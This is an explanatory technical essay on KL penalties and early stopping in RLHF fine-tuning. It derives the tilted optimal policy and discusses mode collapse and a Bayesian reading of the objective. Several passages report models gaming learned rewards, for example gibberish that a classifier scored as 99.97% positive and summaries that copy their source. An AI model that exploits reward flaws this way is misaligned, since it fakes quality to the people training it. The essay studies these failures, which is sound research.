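# KL regularization and early stopping in preference fine-tuning: training that is not meant to converge on the learned reward

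## How models are fine-tuned on human preferences, and what convergence would mean

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers start with a model that already writes fluent text, collect people's judgements about which of its responses are better, and adjust the model to make responses like the preferred ones more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT and then for ChatGPT. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) counts preference fine-tuning as one of three kinds of training that developers apply after pretraining, along with supervised imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

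RLHF trains a model to raise a numerical score, but developers seldom push the score as high as possible. They subtract a penalty for differing from the starting model, stop training early, or do both. The finished model therefore does not maximise the score, and its developers did not intend it to.

### From text predictor to reward model

A pretrained language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text that comes mostly from the web. Given a question, it may continue with more questions instead of answering. It assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x, which makes it a policy in reinforcement learning terms, written π(y|x).

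*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step recipe behind InstructGPT. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. The resulting model usually serves as the reference model, π_ref, the fixed model against which drift is measured in later training. Next, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns a single number, the learned reward r(x, y). The last step needed no human labels. The policy, which is the model being trained, responded to a set of 31,000 prompts, and the team trained it to score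 well with the reward model.

Comparisons contain no scores, only choices, so something has to turn one into the other. Reward models generally rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores predict a coin toss, a lead of one point predicts a 73% preference, and a lead of three points predicts 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) over all pairs of a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r.

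The formula uses only differences between scores, so the learned reward has no natural zero. InstructGPT's developers shifted theirs so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. The data are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and that reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers outside their training group. The learned reward is an estimate of the true reward, meaning whatever the scores are supposed to measure, which nobody observes directly.

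The last step of InstructGPT's training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and shifts the policy in small, capped steps towards responses that scored higher than expected.

### The KL penalty

The usual measure of drift from the reference model is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's:

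KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π.

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. If the policy moves to 90% for A and 10% for B, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not a true distance. Because the average is taken over the policy's own responses, dropping B entirely raises the divergence only to log 2, about 0.69 nats, so a KL penalty discourages the loss of variety but does not rule it out.

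The penalised objective sets this cost against the reward:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The coefficient β is the price of one nat of drift, in units of reward. Let A score 1 and B score 0 in the example, and set β to 1:

| Policy's probability of A | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
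| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The reward alone is highest in the bottom row, while the penalised objective peaks at about 73%. Lowering β to 0.1 moves the peak beyond 99.99%. Doubling all the scores has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

The log ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so small differences per token add up. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues brought this objective to large pretrained language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). On one task with 24-token outputs, they aimed for a divergence of 10 nats, or about 0.4 nats per token. At that divergence, a typical response is about 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference model. They used a feedback rule to hit the target, raising β when the divergence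 was too high and lowering it when the divergence was too low. In *Lecture 10* of the course that goes with his textbook, Lambert describes a later return to a small fixed β and says that many recipes that rely on checkable answers have dropped the penalty.

### What the reward alone would produce

When β is zero, the objective is expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's responses weighted by their probabilities. Moving probability from a lower-scoring response to the top-scoring one always raises this average. It reaches its maximum only when the policy always gives the top-scoring response to each prompt, or splits its probability among responses tied for the top score.

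Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that a perfect reward would not prevent it. Even if the top-scoring text really were the best one, nobody would want a language model that could write nothing else. They argue that the rest of the distribution is worth preserving even when someone wants a single good translation or summary, because the spread of probabilities reflects how uncertain the model is, and the most probable output is often worse than one chosen using the whole distribution. That seems right, though variety clearly matters more for stories than for arithmetic.

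If the reward were perfect, a model trained to convergence on it would lose variety but stay fluent, because the responses it still gave would be good ones. The model loses fluency when the reward leaves something out, and the early experiments show how easily that happens.

The penalty came to language models from KL-control, a branch of control theory in which an agent is penalized for departing from some default behaviour. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then used reinforcement learning to make it obey rules of composition. They gave the two reasons developers still give for limiting optimization of the reward: hand-written rewards are incomplete, and samples should stay diverse. A version trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the original network gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly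 that of a random pick among the 38 options. In a second experiment, on drug-like molecules, they noticed that long chains of carbon could receive unrealistically high scores, and adjusted the reward by hand to correct this.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, rewarded chatbots when their human partners showed positive sentiment, typed more or laughed, and when the bots asked questions. Without a KL penalty, one bot asked a question at every turn and filled each turn to the 30-token limit with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". Bots trained with the penalty wrote plausible, rather cheerful sentences. Human raters gave them total scores of 14.0 to 14.7 across five seven-point scales, compared with 10.6 to 11.9 for the alternatives.

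Ziegler and colleagues then combined most of the parts of the modern method. They used PPO with a KL penalty to fine-tune a pretrained model (a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters) against a reward model trained on human choices. They also tried removing the penalty while rewarding positive-sounding text, as scored by a classifier of product reviews. The policy answered quite different story openings with the same string, which began "! These These These sound flowed instantly", and the classifier rated the output 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness produced slightly more varied gibberish, so the penalty was evidently doing more than keeping the output varied: it also kept the text natural. The team added that the penalty helps keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores are still meaningful.

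### Early stopping, and three meanings of convergence

The other way to limit how far a policy is optimized is early stopping, which means ending training before the objective stops improving. Developers may stop after a set number of steps, when the KL divergence reaches a limit, or when an independent measure of quality starts to fall. They apply the same idea to the reward model. According to Lambert, it is most commonly trained for a single pass through its data to avoid overfitting. The choice of stopping point depends on the measure used. InstructGPT's supervised models began to do worse at predicting held-out answers after one pass, but the team made 16 passes because human ratings kept improving.

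Someone who remarks that such training "converges" could mean three different things.

*Convergence on the objective* means that the optimiser has reached the maximum of the full objective, including the KL penalty. In the two-response example with β at 1, the policy at that maximum picks A 73% of the time.

*Convergence on the learned reward* means that the policy maximises the reward model's score itself. In the example it picks A every time.

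*Convergence on true preferences* means that the learned reward approaches the true reward as comparisons accumulate. It concerns the reward model, not the policy.

With a KL penalty, training does not converge on the policy that maximises the learned reward. When β is 1, even a perfect optimiser would settle at 73% rather than 100%, however long it trained. With early stopping, training does not converge on the optimum of the objective either. The final policy then depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and other details that are not part of the objective. Without a penalty, the objective is the learned reward itself, and early stopping is what prevents the policy from collapsing.

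Runs can fall short of the objective's maximum even when nobody describes them as stopped early. Ziegler and colleagues checked this on a small model with the review classifier as reward, where they could estimate the best achievable policy by drawing many samples from the reference model and reweighting them. After two million training samples, the number used in their main experiments, they found a significant gap between the policy and that optimum, and longer training closed most of it. They also reported that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. Runs that had all reached the maximum of the same objective would have ended at the same divergence, though part of the spread may come from reward models that differed between seeds.

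Converging on people's true preferences is a separate problem, which neither the KL penalty nor early stopping solves. A penalty can keep the policy near text on which the reward model is most reliable, but it does not correct the reward model. More data helps only to the extent that the labellers' choices reflect what the developers wanted. In the same team's summarisation experiments, policies trained with a KL penalty and 60,000 human-labelled comparisons learned to copy. On news articles, 98% of the sentences in their summaries were copied whole from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones for 84% of articles, and they liked a baseline that copied the first three sentences even more. The team suspects that labellers were checking for copying because it is a quick way to verify accuracy. If so, another 60,000 comparisons from the same people would have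 trained the reward model to predict the same preference for copying more accurately.

The dialogue experiments support the same conclusion. The bots that Jaques and colleagues trained with a KL penalty got more of the rewarded reactions from people than the starting model did, but people did not rate their quality any higher.

The crudest demonstration was a bug at OpenAI that reversed the sign of the reward in a training run by Ziegler and colleagues but left the pull towards natural language in place. The instructions had told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the reversed reward favoured it. The team slept through the run, and by the end the model was responding to every prompt, however innocent, with coherent, sexually explicit text.

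## The distribution the KL penalty aims at

In the two-response example, the penalised objective peaked when the policy gave A a probability of about 73%. That figure comes from an exact formula that works for any number of responses. The best policy under a KL penalty is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. For A and B at β = 1, this gives A a probability of e/(e + 1), or 0.731. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this policy the tilted distribution and traces the objective to work on optimal control from the mid-2000s.

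### Deriving the optimum

The derivation takes a few lines of algebra. It is the same for every prompt, so the formulas below omit x. Written as a sum over all possible responses y, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Taking −β outside the sum gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β].

Because r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the three terms combine into one ratio:

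J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The denominator looks like a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to one. Call their sum Z, and divide by it:

Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Writing the denominator as Z π*(y) splits off a constant and leaves a KL divergence:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy, so the only way to raise the objective is to bring π closer to π*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the tilted distribution π* is the unique maximiser. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β KL(π‖π*). This argument requires Z to be finite, which it is whenever the rewards have an upper limit. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) instead proves uniqueness from the strict concavity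 of the penalised objective. A mixture of two different policies always scores higher than the average of their scores, so two different policies cannot both attain the maximum.

Real networks cannot represent every distribution. Dymetman adds that if training can reach only some policies, the best of them is the one with the smallest divergence KL(π‖π*). Korbak and colleagues interpret the same target as a Bayesian posterior. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearrange the formula to get a training method that needs no separate reward model.

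Nobody computes π* for a full-sized model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹¹³ responses of 24 tokens, so training has to approach π* through samples.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3, so the response with the highest reward is also the least likely.

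At β = 1, the multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.718 and e³ ≈ 20.09. The products are 0.900, 0.245 and 0.201, which add up to Z ≈ 1.346. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15. The expected reward is 0.182 × 1 + 0.149 × 3 ≈ 0.63, and the divergence from the reference model is 0.63 − log 1.346 ≈ 0.33 nats.

At β = 0.25, the exponents are four times as large. The multipliers become 1, e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and e¹² ≈ 162,755, and the products become 0.90, 4.91 and 1,627.5. Z is about 1,633, and the third response has probability 0.996. The expected reward is 2.992, and the divergence is 2.992/0.25 − log 1,633 ≈ 4.57 nats. This is close to the maximum of log 100 ≈ 4.61 nats, which a policy would reach by always giving the third response.

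| β | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 3 | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.669 | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.161 | 0.119 | 0.720 | 2.28 | 2.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 2.99 | 4.57 |

As β falls, the middle response first gains probability and then loses it. A response gains only while its reward is above the policy's average reward, and that average passes the middle response's reward of 1 somewhere between β = 1 and β = 0.5.

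### What the tilt changes and what it keeps

Most of the properties of π* follow from comparing two responses. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues use the ratio of their probabilities, in which Z cancels:

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

The optimum depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore doesn't change the optimum. This is convenient because the learned reward has no natural zero.

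As β grows, the reward term matters less and the policy approaches the reference model. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the top-scoring responses. If several tie for the top score, they share it in proportion to their probabilities under the reference model. When β is exactly zero, however, every way of dividing the probability among the tied responses is equally good.

Ties are normal with verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as a unit test and often take only the values 1 and 0. With such rewards, the limit as β approaches 0 is the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. Dymetman derives the success rate at any β from the reference model's own rate. To reach 90%, β has to be about 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and about twice that if it succeeds half the time. The β needed for a given success rate therefore depends on how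 strong the reference model is, even when the rewards are on the same scale.

If two responses have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under π* as under the reference model, at every β. For example, if the reference model gives one correct proof nine times as often as another with the same reward, π* does too.

For any finite reward, a response has zero probability under π* if and only if it has zero probability under the reference model. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) applies this to a training method whose target is a tilt of a frozen reference model. The method can preserve or reweight the kinds of output already in that model, but it cannot add new ones.

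This protects less than it seems to, because language models ordinarily give every sequence some positive probability. The protection therefore depends on how much reward it takes to make a rare response common. A reward lead of β log(p₁/p₂) offsets a reference probability p₁/p₂ times lower. In the three-response example, the third response overtakes the first when β drops below 3/log 90, or 0.67. At β = 0.1, five extra points of reward would offset a reference probability some 10²¹ times lower.

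GX-Chen and colleagues tested this crossover on a toy policy over 100 tokens. Two groups of tokens had high rewards, 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model favoured the lower-scoring group. The formula predicted a crossover at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policies switched groups between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

All of this holds whether or not the learned reward is right. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) considers a model with rare bad outputs for which the learned reward is wrongly higher than for the rest. If the bad outputs have a total probability of 1% and their reward is one point higher, the tilt raises them to half of all outputs at β ≈ 0.22. If their total probability is one in a million, they reach half at β ≈ 0.07. Making the bad outputs 10,000 times rarer therefore lowers the β at which they reach half by only about two thirds.

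### Whether the penalty preserves variety

Many researchers say the KL penalty keeps a model's output varied. Rafailov and colleagues write that it maintains diversity and prevents "mode-collapse to single high-reward answers", and Korbak and colleagues credit it with preserving the fluency and diversity of the original model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* states this as a corollary, arguing that the policy cannot collapse onto one action or a few because π* gives every action some probability.

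The premise of the corollary is true, but nonzero probability guarantees very little variety. At β = 0.25, all three responses in the example remain possible, but 996 in 1,000 samples are the same response.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that common settings make the optimum itself nearly single-moded, where one response, or one kind of response, gets almost all the probability. If so, even a perfect optimiser would lose variety, and better exploration or longer training would not restore it. They give two reasons.

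The KL penalty's target distribution tilts the reference model exponentially toward higher reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value reportedly in common use, the better one becomes about 10⁴³ times more likely. Learned rewards cause the same problem at much larger values of β. At β = 0.1, a one-point lead multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, even though it predicts only a 73% preference among the labellers whose choices trained the reward model.

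The other reason applies when rewards are equal. Correct answers keep their reference ratio, so lowering β does not make a correct answer that the reference model rarely gives more likely relative to the others. This is true but a weaker criticism, because the concentration was already in the reference model and the tilt only fails to remove it. If the reference model spreads its probability evenly over correct answers, so does the optimum.

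Changing the direction of the penalty does not solve the first problem. Some developers use the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference model's responses and has a reputation for keeping all of them covered. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum has a different form, β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that this optimum also concentrates on the best strategy once the reward gap is large compared with β. It concentrates more gradually than the optimum under the usual penalty. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, the forward penalty leaves about 7.5% of the probability on the first response, while the usual penalty leaves 0.06%. At β = 0.001, the forward penalty leaves about 0.03%.

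The clearest experiment used equal rewards, and its results only partly fit the theory. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. The tilted distribution explains a lean towards 1. It explains the near-total loss of 2 only if the original model was already that lopsided, and it cannot explain any run that settled on 2, since such a run had not reached the optimum.

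When β is small, the objective barely penalizes this kind of failure. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. A policy that is always correct and keeps the four-to-one ratio has a divergence of 0.69 nats, while one that always gives the first answer has a divergence of 0.92. The exact optimum keeps both answers, but at β = 0.001, collapsing to the first one lowers the objective by only 0.0002 points of reward, the same as one extra wrong answer in about 4,500.

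The training process can also push a policy towards collapse. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyse an idealised policy that picks one outcome at a time and is trained by gradient ascent on expected reward. The size of each outcome's update is proportional to its current probability, so a small initial difference in probability between two equally good outcomes keeps growing. They say a KL penalty opposes this, but developers have to tune it. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) finds the same winner-take-all result in a model of training with verifiable rewards and no penalty. It attributes the result to the training dynamics, since all correct answers receive the same reward.

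Dymetman focuses more on policies that cannot represent the target. His test case has sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the nine sequences whose first and last tokens match are correct. He restricted the policy so that each token could depend only on the one before it, which meant the last token could not depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. When he lifted the restriction, the policy could represent the target exactly, but training from the reference model still collapsed at small β.

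So the title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper is right about unequal rewards with a small β, where the optimum is concentrated. With equal rewards, much of the collapse seems to come from training that misses the optimum. The paper's proposed remedy raises the reward of good but rare responses until the optimum gives all good responses the same probability. In the 1-or-2 task, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often. This result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because the extra reward also helps the rare answer during training and so would work against either cause.

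Diversity fell less in their chat experiment, which is closer to ordinary preference fine-tuning. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters against a learned reward and measured the average number of functionally distinct answers it gave. The original model scored 4.01, and the models trained with two standard algorithms scored 3.96 and 3.88, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of variety in meaning did fall, from 0.220 to about 0.193. The result suggests that a concentrated target need not produce an equally concentrated model, but it does not refute the mathematics, because those runs may have stopped well short of the optimum.

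*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, also gives practical support for the older belief. Without a penalty, the model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps. A second run started with a penalty of β = 0.005, which was reduced to 0.001 at step 40 and to zero at step 80. Its entropy fell more slowly, and its accuracy kept improving after the first run had levelled off. Since the second run finished with no penalty, the penalty helped by slowing the policy down, not through the shape of a tilted optimum.

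### What remains of non-convergence

Penalised training has a definite target, π*, but π* does not maximise the learned reward. It gives nonzero probability to every response the reference model can produce, so if any of those responses scores below the maximum, the expected reward of π* does too.

The gap between the optimal policy's expected reward and the maximum possible reward depends on β. In the three-response example, the maximum is 3, and the optimal policy's expected reward is 0.63 at β = 1 and 2.99 at β = 0.25. At β = 0.25, a policy that always gave the top-scoring response would fall only 0.0009 short of the best penalised score, a difference too small to detect in any real training run. The optimal policy still does not maximise the reward at this β, but that matters little in practice.

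The formula also describes the objective as written, but the code may optimise a different one. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues examined four common ways of programming the penalty and found that only one, which subtracts the log ratio from the reward, gives an unbiased gradient. Another puts the log ratio directly in the loss function, where its gradient averages to zero, so on average it does not penalise the policy. GRPO, the relative of PPO that DeepSeek used to train R1, puts a different estimator in the loss. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, training with this estimator was stable, but it does not optimise the intended objective. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that it may in effect estimate the forward KL divergence, in which case the optimum would be β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)) instead of the exponential tilt.

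## Reading the penalised objective as Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change probabilities. It starts with a prior, which gives each possibility a probability before the evidence is seen. It then multiplies each of these probabilities by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that possibility were true, and rescales the results to add up to one, giving the posterior.

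The tilted distribution has the same form as a Bayesian posterior, and Korbak and colleagues take the resemblance literally. In their account, the reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) serves as the likelihood, π* is the posterior, and fine-tuning is an approximate way of computing it. They suggest that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for thinking about fine-tuning. Their algebra is correct, but it is less clear what the reward is evidence of, how much weight it deserves, and how closely a trained model approximates the posterior.

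### From reward to posterior

To have an event to condition on in Bayes' rule, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable O, which equals 1 when a response is "optimal". With β set to 1, they define its probability as p(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)). Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward ensures this without changing the optimum. In their example, r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and conditioning on O = 1 yields the reference model's distribution over inoffensive texts.

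The three-response example had rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Subtracting 3 makes the rewards −3, −2 and 0, so the responses count as optimal with probabilities of 0.05, 0.135 and 1. Multiplying these by the prior and rescaling gives 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15, the same as the tilted distribution at β = 1. The total before rescaling is 0.067, which is the probability that a random response from the reference model counts as optimal.

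That total is a rescaled Z, which is out of reach for a real language model. Statisticians often deal with such problems by variational inference: they take a distribution they can work with and adjust it to raise a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. The bound comes from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

log p(O = 1) = log Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ≥ Σ π(y) [r(y)/β + log π_ref(y) − log π(y)].

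The right-hand side is the penalised objective divided by β, so the two sides differ by the shortfall, KL(π‖π*). In the example, the upper bound is log 0.067, or −2.70, and the untrained reference model starts at −2.88, so training can raise the right-hand side by at most 0.18 nats.

The construction comes from control as inference, which Levine (2018) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Each step of a task has its own optimality variable, whose probability is again the exponential of the reward. Conditioning on every step being optimal makes high-reward sequences of actions exponentially more likely. Levine grants that the definition may at first seem "a peculiar and arbitrary choice" but defends it on the grounds that it leads to a natural posterior. He also shows that using exp(r) directly as a weight, without the variable, gives identical results.

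Levine usually assumes a uniform prior over actions, whereas fine-tuning uses the reference language model as the prior. He points out that a non-uniform prior adds no generality, because it can always be included in the reward. A uniform prior with the reward r(y) + β log π_ref(y) gives the same posterior as the reference model with the reward r(y). The formula alone therefore doesn't determine which part is prior knowledge and which is evidence.

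When the environment is random, conditioning on success raises the probability of good luck as well as of good choices, so exact inference produces a policy that gambles. Levine avoids this by holding the environment's behaviour fixed and letting only the policy change. The problem doesn't arise in ordinary text generation, because the next state is just the text so far plus the chosen token, but it may arise when a model browses websites or runs other software.

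### What the reading adds

Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is the most important part of the method, though it is usually seen as a patch that stops reward maximisation from ruining the model. In their view, the penalty replaces the search for the best response with matching a target distribution. Reward maximisation without the penalty leads to collapse, while generative distributional control, which matches a target distribution but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as reward maximisation with the penalty. They infer that matching a target accounts for the success. The comparison does suggest that having a target distribution is what matters, but it doesn't particularly support calling the target a posterior, since a developer who only wants to trade reward against drift ends up with the same formula.

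More usefully, the Bayesian reading separates the choice of target distribution from the choice of how to approximate it. Either choice can go wrong independently, and the model's outputs may lose variety because the target is itself concentrated or because training misses the target.

The separation also puts fine-tuning and the filtering of samples under one account. Suppose a reference model has three responses to a prompt, two clean ones with probabilities of 50% and 30% and one containing a curse word with a probability of 20%. A developer wants a model that never curses but otherwise behaves normally. Let b(y) be 1 if a response contains no curse word and 0 if it does. The target is then

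π*(y) = π_ref(y) b(y) / Z,

where Z is 0.8, the total probability of the clean responses. The clean responses rise to 62.5% and 37.5%, keeping their ratio of five to three, and the third drops to zero. (Korbak and colleagues print the 1 and the 0 the other way round, which would produce a model that does nothing but curse, and the slip recurs in Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024). Their description of the result makes the intended version clear.)

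The developer can reach this target without training by sampling from the reference model until a response contains no curse word, which takes 1.25 attempts on average. The reward here is the log-likelihood log b(y), which is 0 for clean responses and minus infinity for the others, so β has no effect. If the reward were b(y) itself, β would matter, and the optimum would still curse in 8.4% of responses at β = 1 and in about one in 88,000 at β = 0.1.

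Filtering also works for graded rewards. If the developer accepts each sample with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, the accepted samples follow π* exactly. In the earlier three-response example, the filter accepts 6.7% of samples at β = 1 and 1.0% at β = 0.25. The acceptance rate can be far lower when good responses are rarer. With training, the developer doesn't have to generate and reject all those samples each time the model is used.

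Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, apply the idea to models that they can query but not retrain. They run several attempts at a task in parallel, use a separately trained network to predict how much reward each will earn, and at chosen steps drop weak attempts and duplicate strong ones. If the predictions were exact, the distribution of the weighted attempts would approach π* as the number of attempts grew. On simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, the method beat prompting and, with enough computation, also beat models trained with GRPO. These results don't come only from approximating the posterior, because they usually want one answer and keep the best attempt, which is not a random draw from π*. They also fold the environment's responses into the prior, so where those responses are random, their target favours lucky attempts in the way Levine describes.

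### What the reward is evidence of

The optimality variable is a device for turning scores into weights, and nobody observes that a response is optimal. The people who compared responses did supply real evidence, but it was already used to train the reward model before the policy is trained. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls control as inference "computation, not statistical inference".

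More observations normally narrow a posterior. Another 100,000 comparisons would make the learned reward more accurate, but they need not make π* more concentrated, because the developer sets β separately.

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, show how far such a "posterior" can be from what an agent ought to believe. In their example, one action gives a reward of either +2 or −2, and the agent does not know which. Another gives 1, and the rest give slightly less than 1. If +2 and −2 are equally likely, the uncertain action has a 50% chance of being the best. But its expected reward is 0, so with 100 actions, exponentiating the expected rewards at β = 1 gives it a probability of only about 0.4%. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, a 2023 follow-up, concludes that the method ignores the agent's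 uncertainty and can yield arbitrarily poor posteriors.

Both papers are about agents exploring an unknown environment. Fine-tuning against a fixed reward model is closer to controlling a known system, where O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that inference and control can be two views of one problem. Their objection still applies to the true reward. The weight exp(r(y)/β) treats the learned score as exact, so a response unlike anything the labellers saw gets the same weight as a familiar one with the same score. A full Bayesian treatment of human preferences would account for uncertainty about the reward when choosing the policy.

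The Bradley-Terry model makes the interpretation even harder. It gives each response a positive strength, which Lambert writes as e^r, and the ratio of two responses' strengths is the odds that a person prefers the first to the second. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies each response's reference probability by its strength. *BRAIn* (2024) uses strength to represent the probability that a response is good, and proves that the posterior over good responses is then the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

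Treating strengths as probabilities of being good is a large assumption. If people prefer one summary to another 95% of the time, the preferred summary's strength is about 20 times the other's. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the other summary would have at most about a 5% chance of being good. Yet both might be excellent, with nearly everyone noticing the same small advantage.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) defines the event more carefully, calling a response good if a person would prefer it to a fixed baseline response. The probability of this is σ(r(y) − r(baseline)), and its logarithm replaces r(y) as the reward. The transformed reward levels off as r(y) grows because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the baseline in the three-response example has a reward of 1, the three responses are preferred to it with probabilities of 0.27, 0.50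 and 0.88. Conditioning on that preference raises the third response from 1% to 3%, whereas the ordinary tilt raises it to 15% at β = 1 and to 99.6% at β = 0.25.

Since exp(r/β) equals exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, the penalty coefficient also controls how many times the evidence is counted. With β set to 0.1, it is counted ten times. Ten independent judgements could justify a strong update. If ten independent judges compared the third response with the baseline, conditioning on ten wins would raise its probability to 97%. But a reward model gives only one estimate, and counting it ten times repeats its errors without adding evidence.

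Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, more cautiously calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood and the result a generalised Bayes update, whose weights need not be the probabilities of an actual observation. This makes the terminology consistent, but the developer still has to choose β. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account offers limited guidance on such settings.

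The same problem can arise over several rounds of training. In his thesis, Korbak describes alignment as a continual process in which the posterior from one stage becomes the prior for the next. That works if each stage brings new evidence. If a developer trains to the optimum at β = 1, then repeats the process with the result as the new reference model and the same rewards, the final policy is the same as that from a single round at β = 0.5. In the example, the third response goes from 15% to 72% with no new information about what people want.

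### How near training comes to the posterior

A variational approximation can miss part of its target. With the curse word filtered out, the target π* assigns the two clean responses probabilities of 62.5% and 37.5%. If a policy π always gives the first response, KL(π‖π*), the divergence used in penalised training, is only 0.47 nats. The divergence in the opposite order, KL(π*‖π), is infinite because the policy never gives the second response.

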